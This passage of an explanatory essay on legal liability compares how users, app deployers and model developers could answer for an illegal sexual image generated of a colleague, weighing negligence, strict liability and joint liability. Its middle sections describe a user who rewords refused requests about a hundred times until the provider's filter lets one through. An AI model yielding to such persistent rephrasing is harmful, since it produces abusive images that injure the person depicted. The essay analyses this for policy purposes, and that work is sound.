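The developer also chose to offer the model knowing that some failures would remain. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law can't deal with this choice, because courts ask which extra precaution the defendant should have taken and so can do nothing about behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. Weil therefore wants strict liability for the most advanced models.

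Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing a model was itself careless. In a 1951 English case, a cricket ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman in the street. Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. The woman lost because balls very rarely flew that far, but the principle would apply to a model that often caused serious harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury, for instance out of deference to legislators, so Weil's worry has some basis.

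Developers don't seem to rely much on the argument that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit over such behaviour in which the developer had made it. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

### The deployer

The app company knows that its customers edit photographs of people, and it can see what each customer does. Some people in the AI industry, including the entrepreneur Andrew Ng, have argued that liability should attach only to particular applications like this one, and not to the general models underneath them. But Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for model developers indefensible.

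A narrower version is more reasonable. If a university carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan would normally hold the university liable. The developer would share liability only if it had reason to expect such carelessness. Courts already treat the maker of a sound component similarly when another manufacturer builds it into a faulty product.

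One way to choose between the two companies is to place the cost on whichever can avoid the harm most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in 1970. Pearson uses it to argue that developers should pay, because a cautious user would have to avoid many harmless requests, while a developer knows better which ones are dangerous and can block only those.

But the cheapest avoider depends on the facts. In the first version, it is probably the developer, because one check on its servers would cover every app that rents the model. In the second version, the developer already has a good filter, and the missing precaution is a lock on the man's account. If the filter catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a lock after five refusals would cut his chance of success from about 63% to about 5%. The app company can easily add this lock because it can tell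 its users apart, which the developer often can't.

Deployers can't always do what a regulator might want. Hacker and colleagues would put most regulatory duties on deployers and users, but they point out that both are often much smaller than the developer and know less about the technology. Deployers and users may also need information that only the developer has, such as details of the training data. The researchers would therefore require developers to cooperate, with court orders to protect their trade secrets.

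### All three

The fourth position divides responsibility among the user, the deployer and the developer. In its simplest form, each pays in proportion to what it could have prevented. Suppose a court decides that the man could certainly have prevented the picture in the second version, that a lock would have had a 90% chance of preventing it, and that a better filter would have had a 30% chance. These figures add up to 220% because any one of the three could have stopped the picture. The man owes 100/220 of the damages, or about $45,000, the app company about $41,000, and the developer about $14,000.

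Under this approach, the colleague loses $45,000 if the man can't pay. A court would also have to estimate the percentages, which nobody can measure precisely.

Hacker and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability, a rule borrowed from European data protection law that protects the victim better. The victim can claim the whole amount from any one of those responsible, who must then try to recover the others' shares. The companies would agree in writing who does what and publish the main points, but they couldn't use this agreement to turn a victim away. The proposal dates from 2023 and concerns breaches of the high-risk rules in a draft of the EU's AI Act, so applying it to one illegal picture goes further than the paper does.

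The colleague could then collect the full $100,000 from the developer, even if its share was only $14,000. That is hard on the developer, but it can protect itself better than she can, by choosing its deployers carefully, requiring them to lock abusive accounts and making them buy insurance. Small app companies would bear some of this burden through stricter contracts, and a few might not find a developer willing to serve them.

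Hacker and colleagues would end a company's liability once it can no longer influence the model. Beyond that point, they argue, only the user can act, so holding anyone else liable creates no useful incentive.

### Where the positions part

The table shows who would have to answer besides the man.

| Position | One plain request | A hundred attempts | Altered model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
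| Developer, strict liability | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer, negligence | The developer, if it left out a cheap check | Probably nobody, if the filter was good | The developer, if its release was careless |
| Deployer | The app company | The app company, for ignoring 99 refusals | Probably nobody, because the app's makers never saw his requests |
| Joint liability, as Hacker and colleagues propose | Both companies | Both companies, though the app company may owe the developer most of the money | Nobody |

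The case for making a company pay is strong in the first version because the misuse was foreseeable, a cheap check would probably have stopped it, and the man used no sophisticated method.

In the second version, strict liability and negligence lead to different results. Henderson notes that a developer could argue that elaborate prompting breaks the causal link between its model and the harm. That argument is stronger after a hundred attempts than after one, but people have been rewording refused requests since ChatGPT's first weeks, so a developer would struggle to call persistence alone unforeseeable. If the developer's filter was good, the stronger claim is against the app company, which let the man carry on.

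In the third version, strict liability would do the most damage. A developer would have to pay for crimes committed with its model on computers it can't see, and it would have no way to recall the model. A university group or a few volunteers couldn't bear that financial risk. Hacker and colleagues worried similarly about the draft AI Act, which would have made even non-commercial developers analyse every possible high-risk use of a general model. They expected that only companies such as Google and Microsoft could afford this analysis.

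However, ending liability where influence ends could reward developers for giving up control. A company that rents out its model would remain liable, but it would escape liability by publishing the model instead. Ramakrishnan sees a related problem with strict liability. A downloaded model sends no records back to its developer, so victims may struggle to prove which model a criminal used, and the developer could pay less in damages despite choosing the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court could find that kind of release careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it.

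It therefore makes more sense to judge the developer of an open model by what it did while it still controlled the model. A court could ask whether the developer removed sexual images from the training data and tested what the model could do after further training. Small developers could meet such a standard more easily than they could pay for every later crime.

The colleague would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the picture. Other free models were available, so the man might have made it anyway. American courts sometimes relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled in 1998 that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, this can be enough to infer that the act caused it. The rule helps victims when nobody can know what would otherwise have happened,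 but it would help the colleague less if the man had three other models on his computer.

### The incentive not to look

A developer that tests its model can use the results to show that it was careful. But Ramakrishnan points out that the same results can help a victim's lawyers prove that the developer knew about a danger, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that cares only about money may therefore prefer not to test.

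Strict liability only partly solves this problem. The victim no longer has to prove carelessness, but evidence of it can still lead a jury to award more. Test results may also help the victim prove that the model caused the harm, and this evidence is more damaging to the company under strict liability because causation is nearly all the victim has to prove.

Negligence lawsuits can bring some of this information out, because victims have a reason to look for it. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Lawsuits come after the harm, however, and can't uncover the results of tests that nobody ran.

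Makers of cars and chemicals test their products partly because regulators can force them to. Ramakrishnan wants similar supervision for AI, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate the risks properly. Courts could help by treating a failure to run standard tests as evidence of carelessness. However, developers would first need legal permission to test whether their models can produce CSAM.
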